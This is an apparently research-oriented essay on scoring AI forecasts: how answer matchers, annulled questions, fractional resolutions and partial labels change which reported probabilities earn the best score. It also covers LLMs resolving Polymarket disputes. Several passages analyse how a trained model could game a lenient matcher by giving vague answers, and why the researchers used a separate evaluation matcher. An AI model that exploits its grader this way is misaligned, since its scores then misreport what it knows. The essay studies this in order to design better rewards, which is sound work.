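Suppose a question asks where two governments will sign a treaty, and they sign it in Paris. "Paris", "France" and "Europe" are all true answers. A matcher that accepts only answers with the same meaning as the recorded outcome would sort answers into separate classes, as a scoring rule for an exclusive list requires. A matcher that accepts any true answer would let the classes overlap, because every treaty signed in Paris is also signed in France, but a treaty signed in France may not be signed in Paris. Honest probabilities for the three answers could then sum to more than 1, as with the overlapping lists in the previous section. Requiring the answers in a set to be different would not prevent this, because "Paris", "France" and "Europe" already meet that requirement.

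The single-answer reward still produces honest confidence, because the matcher either accepts or rejects a given answer, but it can favor vague answers over exact ones. Suppose the question is who will win a literary prize. The model can name a novelist who has a 0.3 chance of winning, or it can answer "a European novelist", which has a 0.9 chance of being true. Assume that the matcher always accepts the right name, never accepts a false answer, and accepts a true but vague answer with probability a. The expected reward is 0.3² = 0.09 for the name and (0.9a)² = 0.81a² for the vague answer, so the vague answer has the higher expected reward whenever a is more than one third. Its expected reward is 0.20 if the matcher accepts half of true but vague answers, and 0.81 if it accepts all of them.

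The threshold of one third is 0.3 divided by 0.9. It would be the same under any reward that meets the conditions of Damani and colleagues' theorem, or under a reward for accuracy alone, because in each case the answer most likely to be accepted has the highest expected reward. So training for calibration doesn't create the incentive to be vague, although squaring the probabilities increases the vague answer's advantage from three-to-one to nine-to-one. Harder questions have lower thresholds. If the best name has a 0.05 chance of being right and the vague answer has a 0.95 chance, the vague answer has the higher expected reward once the matcher accepts more than one such answer in 19.

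A leniency of one half also changes what the stated probability means. The model's honest confidence in "a European novelist" becomes 0.45, although it is 90% sure that the winner will be one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) prompts the model to consider "ambiguities in answer or grading" when it states its confidence. That should improve calibration against the matcher's decisions, but a reader can't tell whether 0.45 reflects doubt about the prize or about the matcher.

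Matchers can also be too strict. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact spelling. When asked for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, their model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4, but the recorded answer was "Lithuanian-born French". The model's answer therefore earned −0.16, whereas a lenient matcher would have given it 0.64. Reversing a matcher's decision always changes the reward by 2q, where q is the model's confidence, so matching errors affect the reward most when the model is confident. Exact spelling also requires the model to predict how the record will phrase a fact, which doesn't help people who want to know the fact.

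### OpenForesight

Chandak and colleagues tried to keep vague and overlapping answers out of their training set, OpenForesight, by filtering the questions. They started with 248,321 news articles from June 2023 to April 2025. One language model, DeepSeek-v3, wrote three questions from each article, and another, Llama-4-Maverick, did most of the filtering.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
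| Keep questions that the article settles without ambiguity | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or drop questions that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Drop numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Keep questions that resolve after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

The second step rejects any question that could have more than one correct answer. Answers must be short, usually one to three words, and appear word for word in the article. Excluding numerical answers avoids having to decide whether "about 40%" matches 41.3%. About 45% of the remaining answers are people's names, which are seldom vague, but 20% are places, where vague answers are much easier to give.

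Filtering the questions seems to have helped, since a model trained on 10,000 fully filtered questions did better than one trained on 30,000 from which the researchers had removed only leaked answers. But overlap is hard to exclude completely. Chandak and colleagues illustrate open-ended forecasting by asking in which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% by September 2025. This would have two correct answers if the government bought two such stakes. For their test set, they also checked manually for multiple correct answers, and 302 of the original 1,000 questions passed all the filters.

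The matcher during training was Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model instructed to match strictly but accept common aliases. For evaluation, the researchers switched to Llama-4-Scout so that a model that had learned to exploit the first matcher would not automatically score higher. The two matchers agreed on about 97% of answers to 207 validation questions, and the researchers agreed with the matchers' grading in over 95% of cases.

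These rates are reassuring about ordinary answers but are weak evidence about vague ones. If 4% of a model's answers were vague and the matcher wrongly accepted them all, the matcher could still be 96% accurate overall. Whether a model can raise its score by being vague depends on the acceptance rate among vague answers alone. Using a second matcher does not solve this if both are lenient in the same way.

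#### Three rewards and the answer "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards on their validation questions. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that its average Brier-style score was negative, which is worse than always stating a confidence of 0. The Brier-style reward described above improved both calibration and accuracy, but the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near 0 on about 40% of attempts. Adding a point for each correct answer cut that share to about 4%. This combined reward gave the highest accuracy and matched the Brier-style reward on calibration and accuracy taken together.

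The expected rewards help explain the result. Under the Brier-style reward, an honest guess with a 5% chance of being correct earns 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, and "Unknown" earns 0. That difference is too small for the model to learn much from. If the model is slightly overconfident and states 0.15, the guess earns −0.0075 and "Unknown" is better. With the extra point, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q², where p is the chance of being correct and q is the stated confidence. The reward is still highest at q = p, but the honest guess now earns 0.0525 and the overconfident one earns 0.0425.

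*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead gives the model an explicit option to abstain. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. A model should then abstain whenever its confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), or 50% if λ is 1. This suits a medical assistant better than a forecaster, since many useful forecasts concern possibilities well below 50%.

#### Results

In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 free-form questions raised Qwen3-8B's validation accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and its Brier-style score from −0.009 to 0.086. A model with 22.4% accuracy that gave every answer a probability of 0.224 would score 0.05, so the trained model had also learned to give higher probabilities to answers that were more likely to be correct.

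The final model, OpenForecaster8B, answered 33% of the test questions correctly. Its Brier-style score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters, although several larger models were more accurate. Chandak and colleagues also ran the consistency checks described in the previous section. Their detailed results show that guaranteed trading profits fell by 15%, much less than the 44% given in the main text, and that results on the check on opposites got worse.

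Validation accuracy by question type gives a little evidence on whether the model learned to be vague. After training, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 45.2% on questions beginning with "where" and doubled to 29.3% on "what" questions. If the model had learned to name countries instead of cities, and the matcher had accepted those answers, accuracy on the "where" questions should have risen, but there were only 14 of them. A better test would compare how specific the answers are before and after training.

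### Ways to make precision pay

The easiest remedy is to fix the answer format. OpenForesight's resolution criteria specify whether the answer should be a full name, a country, or a date with day, month and year. If the treaty question requires a city, "France" is wrong. This seems the best default whenever the question writer knows what level of detail matters. However, it loses information, because a model that is 90% sure of France but only 30% sure of Paris can report only the 30%.

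Graded credit keeps more of that information. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) gave each of 12,452 factual questions a list of correct answers, ordered from most to least precise. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any entry, and its informativeness is e^(−λ(i − 1)), where i is its position in the list. The first entry earns 1, and each step down multiplies the credit by the same factor. A language model wrote the less precise answers. In a manual check of 124 questions, all of these answers were true, but 6% were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

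Yona and colleagues also tested a method that makes answers coarser when the model is unsure, by sampling several answers and reporting what they have in common. Asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different dates in 1958, so the method would answer "1958". Accuracy under the graded lists rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average. Ordinary answers gained little from the lists because the models tended to give specific answers even when they were wrong. A vague answer is therefore sometimes the most honest one available rather than a way to cheat.

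The lists do not include stated confidences, so a training reward would have to combine the lists with confidences. One could multiply the whole Brier-style reward by a weight w that depends on how precise the answer is. Honest confidence remains optimal, and the expected reward becomes wp². In the prize example, with a matcher that accepts every true answer, the vague answer earns less than the name only if its weight is below one ninth. If the best name had only a 0.1 chance, the vague answer would still earn more at a weight of 0.1, which seems right.

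The weight must apply to wrong answers too, so the matcher has to judge how precise "Germany" is even when the recorded answer is "Paris". If the weight reduces only the reward for accepted answers, a model with confidence p in an answer of weight w scores best by reporting wp/(wp + 1 − p). A model that is 90% sure of an answer with half weight would state 82%. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids absolute targets because a right-or-wrong label fits partially correct answers badly. It rewards a model for being more confident in its better attempts than in its worse ones. That can improve the ordering of forecasts, but correct ordering alone does not ensure that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

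A third remedy subtracts what an uninformed guess would earn. Let b be the share of comparable questions on which the same answer would be right. For "Europe" as the site of a treaty, b might be 0.6. The obvious method is to subtract the score that a forecaster stating b would have received on the same outcome. If a model reports its true probability p of being right, its expected score is then (p − b)². The serious flaw is that this rewards a model for giving an answer it rates as certainly wrong. A model that is certain the governments will sign in Asia can answer "Europe" with a confidence of 0 and still have an expected score of 0.36.

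Subtracting the fixed amount b² avoids this, since an honest model's expected score is then p² − b². If "a European novelist" is true of 87% of comparable prizes, a model that assigns it a 90% probability has an expected score of about 0.05. A name with a 30% chance of being right and a 1% base rate has an expected score of about 0.09, so the exact answer scores higher. The deduction must depend on the answer given, because subtracting the same amount from every answer to a question would change nothing, particularly under GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same question. Estimating b is hard because someone has to decide which prizes are comparable, and do so for any answer the model might write.

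Training can also keep the confidence reward from affecting which answer the model gives. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) generate the answers first and then train the model only to judge how likely each one is to be wrong. The confidence reward can't make those answers vaguer, although the training that produced them still could. In their test, a Brier reward used this way cut the calibration error on trivia from 42% to 16%, but on mathematics problems unlike the training data, the error ended at 33%, about where it started.

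Stricter matchers help only if they reject vague answers more often than they reject correct ones. In the prize example, if a matcher wrongly rejects a fraction e of correct names, being vague becomes the better strategy once the matcher accepts more than (1 − e)/3 of true but vague answers. If it rejects 40% of correct names because of middle initials and transliterations, that threshold falls from 33% to 20%. Before training, developers should therefore separately measure how often a matcher rejects correct answers and how often it accepts vague ones. They can test the second rate with the lists by Yona and colleagues, for example by submitting "England" where the record has "Westcliff-on-Sea" and counting how often the matcher accepts it.

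## What is rewarded when a question is annulled or only partly resolved?

An answer matcher has to accept or reject an answer, but human resolvers can also annul the question, record something between yes and no, or report that the answer is A or B without being able to say which. Each of these options can change which forecast earns the best expected score.

### Annulment

Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, for example because reports conflict, and as "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. It doesn't score forecasts on either kind of question, so both have the same effect on forecasters' incentives.

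Let q be the forecaster's belief that the answer is yes. Let r₁ be the chance that the question resolves if the answer is yes, and r₀ the chance that it resolves if the answer is no. An annulled question adds nothing to the score S, so a report of p has an expected score of

q r₁ S(p, yes) + (1 − q) r₀ S(p, no).

The two weights no longer sum to 1, but dividing both by their total changes only the scale. The result is the expected score of a forecaster who believes

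q r₁ / (q r₁ + (1 − q) r₀).

Under any strictly proper rule, this is therefore the best report. It is the probability of yes given that the question resolves.

Suppose the probability of yes is 0.4, and the organiser annuls the question half the time when the answer is no but never when it is yes. The question then resolves yes with probability 0.4 and no with probability 0.3, so the best report is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Prices shift in the same way in a market that refunds all trades on an annulled question. A trader who pays c for a yes share gains 1 − c if the question resolves yes and loses c if it resolves no, so the trader breaks even on average when c is about 0.57.

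The effect of annulment depends on the ratio r₁/r₀, by which it multiplies the odds of yes. If the ratio is 1, annulment is harmless. An organiser could annul 90% of all questions at random and honest forecasts would still score best, although comparing forecasters would require ten times as many questions. A government shutdown that halts data collection is harmless to a question about hurricanes, but not to one about whether Congress will pass a budget on time.

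A ratio other than 1 can mislead readers of the forecast. Anyone who takes 0.57 for the chance of the event overestimates it by 17 percentage points. The forecaster's record doesn't show this error, because 57% of the questions that resolve after a forecast of 57% resolve yes, which is perfect calibration. The gap appears only if someone finds out what happened on the annulled questions. An organiser who knows the resolution rates for yes and no can remove the gap by dividing each score by the rate for that answer. Here that means counting every resolved no twice, which makes 0.4 the best report again.

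In the extreme case, r₀ = 0, questions either resolve yes or are annulled, so the best report is 1 for any event that has any chance of happening. Metaculus warns against questions whose only realistic outcomes are yes and annulment, because they create a bias and bad incentives.

*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay on the play-money prediction market Manifold, describes how somebody could exploit annulment. The creator of a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas bets everything on yes. If no aliens come, the creator points out that the question never specified extraterrestrial aliens, argues about fairness, and suggests refunding everyone. Even a chance of a refund is valuable. Suppose a trader buys yes at 0.40 when the true chance is 0.4, and half of the no outcomes end in a refund. The trader gains 0.60 with probability 0.4 and loses 0.40 with probability 0.3,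 for an expected profit of 0.12 a share. Without refunds, the bet would break even on average. The essay's rule of thumb is that annulment may be the least unfair result if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whatever the answer, which is the condition r₁ = r₀.

Annulment can also apply to only some of the forecasts on a question. Metaculus forecasters often like retroactive closure, which moves a question's closing time to before the event once the outcome is known. Suppose a question asks whether someone will resign before a deadline, and it would close retroactively one week before any resignation. A forecaster gives a 0.1 chance to a resignation within a week, 0.3 to a later one before the deadline, and 0.6 to none. The honest forecast is 0.4, but today's forecast counts only if nobody resigns within the week, so the report with the best expected score is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.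 Metaculus therefore ignores such closing rules whenever the timing of an event affects the answer.

### Scoring "annulled" as a third answer

The organiser can instead add annulment to the list of possible answers. Exactly one of yes, no and annulled will then be correct, so the forecaster's best report is what it actually believes, which is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A reader can still recover the old number, the probability of yes if the question isn't annulled, by dividing 0.4 by 0.7.

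Under the log score, the change keeps the old score and adds a second one. If the question resolves yes, the score is

ln 0.4 = ln 0.7 + ln 0.57.

The last term is what the forecaster would have scored without the third answer, and ln 0.7 is the score for predicting that the question would resolve. An organiser can publish the two parts separately. This is useful because predicting annulment mostly means predicting what the organiser will do, and a benchmark's designers may not want to mix that skill with knowledge of the world. The Brier score doesn't split into these two parts as neatly.

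The three probabilities still give only a range for the chance of the event itself. The question will be recorded as yes with probability 0.4 and annulled with probability 0.3, and the event may also happen in some unknown share of the annulled cases. The event's probability therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.7. This range is wide, but the reader can see it, and it narrows as annulment becomes less likely.

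A proposal at Manifold would apply the third answer to markets by letting people buy shares that pay out if a market is annulled. Manifold would also no longer take back the profits of traders who sold their shares before an annulment, an unpopular side effect of refunds that can leave traders with a negative balance. Manifold now reserves annulment for moderators and staff, and tells creators not to write markets that rely on it.

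### Conditional questions

Sometimes the organiser wants the probability given that a question resolves. Metaculus offers pairs of conditional questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today, and whether it will rain tomorrow if it stays dry today. Once today's weather is known, Metaculus annuls the question whose condition failed and scores the other normally. By the derivation above, the best report on each question is the conditional probability, because the condition decides whether the question resolves.

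The same calculation applies whether annulment is accidental or deliberate, and readers can tell which probability to expect only from the question's wording. A commenter on the Manifold essay gives the example of Forte, a horse withdrawn on the morning of the 2023 Kentucky Derby. Suppose a horse has a 0.8 chance of starting and a 0.25 chance of winning if it starts. A market that resolves no if the horse is withdrawn should trade at 0.20, the probability that it runs and wins. A market that refunds its traders should trade at 0.25, the probability that it wins if it runs. Both are reasonable things to forecast, but bettors usually want the second, so bookmakers void bets on withdrawn horses.

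The same commenter describes a Manifold market on the 2024 US presidential election that had no answer for Kamala Harris. She could not be added after Joe Biden withdrew, and the moderators decided to annul the market only if she won. They also changed the title to reflect the new rule, which made the question conditional on Harris not winning. If Donald Trump had a 0.50 chance, Harris 0.49 and everyone else 0.01, a share in Trump should then have cost 0.50/0.51, or about 98 cents.

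Conditional questions give forecasters poor incentives when the forecast affects whether the condition holds. The Manifold essay describes a market on whether the author would be happy with a virtual reality headset, which the author will annul if a low market price leads them not to buy one. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% has no reason to push the price that low, so the price stays too high. If the price stayed at 10%, the author wouldn't buy the headset and the trader would only get a refund, even if the estimate was right. If the price recovered and the author bought the headset and liked it, the trader would lose money.

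A Brier score creates the opposite temptation. Let D(p) be the chance that the author buys after a forecast of p, and suppose that an annulled question adds zero to the forecaster's total penalty. The expected penalty is then

D(p) × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)].

A forecaster can reduce the expected penalty to zero by reporting a probability so low that the author never buys. Dividing the score by D(p), the probability that the author buys given the forecast, cancels D(p) in the expected score and makes p = q the best report again. Frongillo and Kash's general formula for scoring forecasts that guide decisions includes the same division. It requires the author to buy with some probability even when the forecast is low. If that probability is 5%, each such purchase counts twenty times, so a few unlucky purchases can dominate the forecaster's record.

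### Questions that resolve to a fraction

Resolvers sometimes record a number between 0 and 1 instead of cancelling the question. Polymarket's *Resolution*, as of May 2026, says the voters who settle disputes can choose "Unknown/50-50", and a share in either answer then pays $0.50. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* says this outcome is for markets without an objective, verifiable answer, not for those that are merely controversial or badly worded. On Manifold, a market's creator can resolve a yes-or-no question to any percentage, although the site recommends a full yes or no unless there is a good reason not to. Metaculus doesn't allow fractions on yes-or-no questions.

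Let y be the recorded fraction and m the forecaster's expected value for it. The expected Brier score is

E(p − y)² = (p − m)² + Var(y),

where Var(y) is the variance of the fraction, which the forecaster can't affect. The natural extension of the log score is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Its expected value is m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p), the same as for a yes-or-no question on which the forecaster's belief is m. Both rules therefore reward reporting m, the expected fraction.

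One number can therefore describe two different situations. A forecaster who is certain that a question will resolve at 50-50 should report 0.5, and so should one who expects a full yes or a full no with equal probability. The first gets a Brier score of 0, the best possible, and the second gets 0.25, but the extended log score is −0.69 for both.

The difference comes from how the Brier score handles fractions. An organiser could instead take a weighted average of the score for yes and the score for no, which gives

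y(1 − p)² + (1 − y)p² = (p − y)² + y(1 − y).

Both forecasters then score 0.25. The extra term doesn't depend on p, so incentives are unchanged, and forecasters who answered the same questions keep the same ranking. The term does affect comparisons between scores on different sets of questions. Under the plain squared difference, many 50-50 resolutions lower a benchmark's average Brier score, so it looks easier than a benchmark without them even if the forecasters are no better.

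Splitting a payout between several answers works the same way. In the earlier example of three companies that might release a model, suppose the organiser splits the payout equally among those that do. The best report is then each company's expected share, which is the same 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 as when the resolver picks one true answer at random.

Resolving unclear questions at 0.5 moves forecasts toward 0.5, which matters most for unlikely events. The table shows the best forecast to report for three sets of beliefs about how a question will resolve.

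| Yes | No | Unclear | Best report if unclear questions are annulled | Best report if they pay half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 0.035 |

In the last row, a 5% chance of a 50-50 resolution more than triples the price of a long shot. Someone who reads 3.5 cents as a 3.5% chance of the event overestimates it, because most of that price comes from the possible 50-50 resolution. The Polymarket Guide notes that prices often settle near 50 cents once traders expect a 50-50 resolution. For markets on whether an asset's price will rise or fall, Polymarket now avoids this problem by automatically comparing two average prices and counting a tie as a rise.

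A better fraction for an unclear outcome would be the resolver's own probability that the answer is yes. Suppose a question has a 0.4 chance of a clear yes, 0.3 of a clear no and 0.3 of an unclear outcome, and that a third of unclear outcomes are really yes. The event then has a probability of 0.4 + 0.3/3 = 0.5. If a calibrated resolver records one third for the unclear outcomes, the best report is also 0.5. Under annulment, the best report would be 0.57, and under a 50-50 resolution it would be 0.55.

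The Manifold essay favours this kind of resolution when something has partly or ambiguously happened, and gives "this counts as 75% YES" as an example. But 75% can mean that the event three-quarters happened or that the resolver is 75% sure it happened, and forecasts are scored the same way in both cases. The resolution also depends heavily on one person's judgement. Resolving to the market's own price avoids relying on that judgement, but gives traders an incentive to move the price and hold it there. In the headset market, a trader with enough money could push the price to 1%, ensuring that the author doesn't buy the headset, and collect when the market resolves to 1%. The essay doubts that anyone would risk it, since the author might buy the headset anyway.

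### When the record says "A or B"

A resolver may be able to narrow down the answer without identifying it. Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem as learning from partial or weak labels. In *Consistency of Losses for Learning from Weak Labels*, Cid Sueiro, García-García and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of a photo whose caption names three racing drivers, Alonso, Vettel and Webber. A face in the photo is then labelled "Alonso or Vettel or Webber". The label contains three names but only one is correct, unlike the overlapping lists discussed earlier, where more than one answer can be true.

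Suppose exactly one of three companies has won a secret contract, and a forecaster gives A a 0.6 chance, B 0.3 and C 0.1. A document later rules out one of the two losers, each with equal probability. If A won, the record is "A or B" half the time and "A or C" the other half.

The simplest approach rewards the wrong forecast. It scores the forecast once for each company in the record, as if both had won, and adds the scores. Company A appears in the record with probability 0.8, B with 0.65 and C with 0.55. Since these sum to 2, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting half of each, or 0.40, 0.325 and 0.275. These probabilities are much closer together than the forecaster's actual beliefs because losers also appear in the record by chance.

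Cid-Sueiro's *Proper losses for learning from partial labels* (2012) gives the condition for avoiding this. It starts from a matrix M that links true answers to records:

| Record | If A won | If B won | If C won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B or C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The organiser sees only the record, so it must assign a score to each row. If a given company won, the forecaster's expected score is the average of the row scores, weighted by the entries in that company's column. By Cid-Sueiro's theorem, a scoring rule for records is proper exactly when these column averages form a proper scoring rule for true answers. This holds because averaging over records and then over companies gives the forecaster's overall expected score.

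The organiser can therefore start from the ordinary Brier score and look for row scores with the right averages. Let S(A) be the ordinary score if A won. For the record "A or B", the solution is

S(A) + S(B) − S(C).

The other two records follow the same pattern, adding the scores of the named companies and subtracting the score of the one ruled out. If A won, the record is equally often "A or B" and "A or C", so the scores for B and C cancel on average, leaving S(A).

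For the forecast of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ordinary Brier scores are 0.26 if A won, 0.86 if B won and 1.26 if C won. The corrected score is −0.14 for "A or B", 0.66 for "A or C" and 1.86 for "B or C". The first two should average to the ordinary score for A, and they do, because the negative score for "A or B" offsets the inflated score for "A or C". With the log score, a forecaster who gives C a probability of zero gets an unlimited reward whenever the record is "A or B", but also risks an unlimited penalty. The corrected Brier score never falls below −0.5, which makes it much safer for training a model on a limited number of questions.

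#### The derivation from convex functions

Frongillo and Kash reach the same result from the tangent argument that characterises ordinary scoring rules. If the forecaster's beliefs are the vector η, its beliefs about the record are Mη. The expected score of any fixed report is therefore still a linear function of η, which is all that the tangent argument needs. With higher scores counted as better, every proper score for the records has the form

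G(p) + G′(p) · (v − p),

where G is a convex function, G′(p) is its slope in each direction, and the dot means multiplying the entries in pairs and adding them up. An ordinary scoring rule has the same form, with v equal to 1 for the true answer and 0 for the others. Here v is M⁺ applied to the record, where M⁺ is a left inverse of M, a matrix that undoes it. For the record "A or B", v is (1, 1, −1), which accounts for the signs in the corrected Brier score. Cid-Sueiro calls v a virtual label. Its average over the possible records is the true answer, even though no single record reveals that answer.

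The left inverse exists only if the records carry enough information. If the document said "A or B" whenever either company won, the first two columns of M would be identical, and no scoring rule could reward the forecaster for distinguishing A from B. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) calls a matrix with a left inverse reconstructible. Frongillo and Kash add that any kind of record works, not only a set of answers, if its probabilities depend linearly on those of the true answers. This includes records that are wrong, which a later section discusses.

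#### What the organiser has to know

The organiser doesn't always need the whole matrix. Suppose the document sometimes names the winner outright, and the organiser uses the ordinary score in those cases. If A won, the average score is S(A) for both exact and ambiguous records, so their relative frequency doesn't matter. Cid-Sueiro shows that the rule stays proper even if ambiguity is more common for some winners than for others. The organiser only needs to know that the record includes the true answer and that any extra name is equally likely to be either of the others.

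Honest probabilities are harder to recover when questions are annulled. An annulled question in effect records only that the answer was "yes or no", and Cid-Sueiro finds that honest probabilities can't be recovered if the rates of missing labels are unknown and may differ between answers. Ignoring the unlabelled cases generally introduces a bias, as in the example where 0.4 became 0.57.

Wrong assumptions about how the record lost detail can make a corrected score reward the wrong probabilities. In one of Cid-Sueiro's examples, the true probabilities of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, and ambiguous records pair A with B more often than chance would. The best report under the corrected score is then 0.465, 0.285 and 0.25, which nearly doubles B's probability and cuts C's by more than a third. Switching from the Brier score to the log score doesn't change this, because the best report is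 the same under every strictly proper rule.

Cid-Sueiro notes that the matrix is generally unknown and can't be estimated from partially labelled data, and *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (2020) calls knowledge of the process a strong requirement. To estimate the matrix, an organiser would need a sample of questions whose full answers later emerged.

A simpler rule applies to records that Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021) call proper in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*. According to *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2023), records are proper when the chance of recording a given set is the same whichever of its members is true. The contract document meets this condition because the chance of recording "A or B" is 0.5 whether A or B won.

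With such records, the organiser can score a forecast by the logarithm of the total probability it gave to the set, which is ln 0.9 for "A or B". This rewards honesty because it amounts to an ordinary log score for predicting the record. Let C be the chance of the record when one of its members is true. The forecast then implies a probability of C × 0.9 for the record "A or B", and the logarithm of that is ln C + ln 0.9. The forecaster can't affect ln C, so the organiser can leave it out and doesn't need to know C. For an annulled question, the set contains every answer, so the score is ln 1 = 0. The rule still rewards honesty provided annulment is equally likely whatever the answer, as before.

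The simple rule fails when the condition does not hold. Suppose the resolver always recognises a win by B or C, but records half of A's wins as "A or B". The same forecaster then gives probability 0.3 to each of the records "A", "B" and "A or B", and 0.1 to "C". The forecaster's best report under the simple rule is 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C, even though they think A is twice as likely as B. An organiser who knew that every "A or B" was really a win for A could score it that way.

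## How often are questions unclear, and how well do AI systems resolve them?

Published rates of unclear questions range from about 0.3% to 8%, partly because researchers count different things. Some count questions an expert would reject on reading them, some count annulments, and others count formal disputes. An organiser can mostly ignore the bias from annulment when annulling one question in a thousand, but not when annulling one in ten.

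### Writing and screening 1,499 questions

Bosse and colleagues started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. An AI agent with web access drafted up to seven questions from each, and another agent added background and precise criteria. This produced 14,073 questions, which more agents then screened.

The agent that screened for ambiguity checked whether each question defined its key terms, gave a time zone for each deadline and stated its thresholds exactly. It also checked whether a technicality could make the question resolve against its spirit, and whether ten people who read the question and the source would agree on the answer. It graded each question "bad", "meh", "good" or "great", and only "great" passed. Another agent used the same scale to judge whether the question was worth forecasting, and a third had to be more than 95% confident that an AI agent could resolve it. About one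 question in nine remained after the screening and the removal of duplicates.

Outside forecasters read 149 of the generated questions. They accepted 75%, rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Another expert resolved a random 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average, and concluded that three should be annulled. All three failed because data was missing, not because of a vague word. One lost its data to the government shutdown mentioned earlier, and for the other two, the sources allowed by the criteria did not publish the required data. Bosse and colleagues put the annulment rate at 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is above 3% because they started by treating every possible rate as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one annulled question and one normal question to the sample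 (4/102).

The researchers compare this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their questions match or exceed human-written ones. That conclusion seems too strong, because the interval includes 8% and the paper cites no source for the Metaculus figure. Metaculus questions can also stay open for years, which leaves more time for something to happen that the wording doesn't cover, whereas these questions all resolved within about three months. It is also unclear how much the screening helped, because the researchers resolved only the questions that passed it.

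### What the automatic resolver got wrong

The automatic resolver recorded 436 of the 1,499 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled 5. It made four mistakes on the 100 questions that the expert checked: one false yes, one false no and two missed annulments. Bosse and colleagues estimate its error rate at 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

Annulment was the resolver's clearest weakness. If 3.9% is the right annulment rate, it should have annulled about 58 questions instead of 5. All five annulments came from the tiebreaker, Claude Opus 4.5, and the three Gemini 3 Pro agents alone would have annulled none. Bosse and colleagues explain that Gemini tended to accept search snippets at face value without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. The published prompt may also have contributed, since it is worded for a yes-or-no answer and mentions annulment only in passing.

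The agents also treated an absence of search results as proof that nothing had happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under particular executive orders. The Gemini agents found no results suggesting it had, and resolved the question incorrectly. The same inference would be safe for a US attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported, but new entries in a government database may get no coverage. Most AI agents the researchers had used struggled with search forms, pages that load data after a click, and long PDFs, so they often couldn't check the database itself.

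This kind of mistake turns a true yes into a recorded no. The hand-checked sample contained only one false no, which is too few to estimate how common the mistake is. But many questions can resolve no only if the resolver establishes that something didn't happen, so there are many opportunities to make it.

A more careful model can avoid some of these errors. One question was whether the US transport department would list certain grants on its website during a set period. Gemini looked at the current page, saw a "last updated" date inside the period and resolved the question. Depending on the prompt, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found copies of the page from that period in an internet archive.

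The Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. Even the two copies with identical prompts disagreed on 70. When two of the three agreed, Opus gave the majority answer 74% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that a question is difficult, but agreement is less reassuring, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Disputes on Polymarket

Polymarket settles its markets through UMA, a system in which somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond. The answer stands unless somebody else challenges it in time. If they do, holders of UMA's tokens vote. UMA says that 98% of proposed answers go unchallenged, and that more than 80% of disputes arise because somebody proposed an answer too early. About 0.4% of proposals lead to a dispute over the content of the answer. In a later post, UMA put the overall dispute rate at about 1.3%.

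These rates are a poor guide to how many questions are unclear. A challenger has to put up money, so an ambiguous market with little trading may never attract a dispute. Disputes can also arise in clear markets if somebody proposes the winner before the match has ended.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found 558 disputed markets among the 140,582 on Polymarket in October 2025 (0.4%). The total includes markets that were still open and might yet be disputed. Sports accounted for 32% of the disputes, politics for 20% and cryptocurrency for 17%.

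Wen and colleagues asked five language models with web search to find the right answer for the 259 disputed markets that had reached a final resolution. They asked each model three times and took its majority answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the final outcome on 89.6% of markets, Qwen Max on 89.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0%, GPT-4o on 78.4%, and a version of GPT-4o built for search on 71.4%. The top three are effectively tied, since only four markets separate them.

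A model can agree with a vote without being right, because voters can misread the criteria or, as in the dispute over Zelenskyy's suit, settle a question on which reasonable people still disagree. Suppose the voters were right in 90% of these disputes. With the same measured agreement, DeepSeek's accuracy would be 99.6% if it disagreed with the voters every time they were wrong, but 79.6% if it agreed with them every time they were wrong. A model that reads the same news as the voters may well make the same mistakes, so the higher figure shouldn't be the default assumption.

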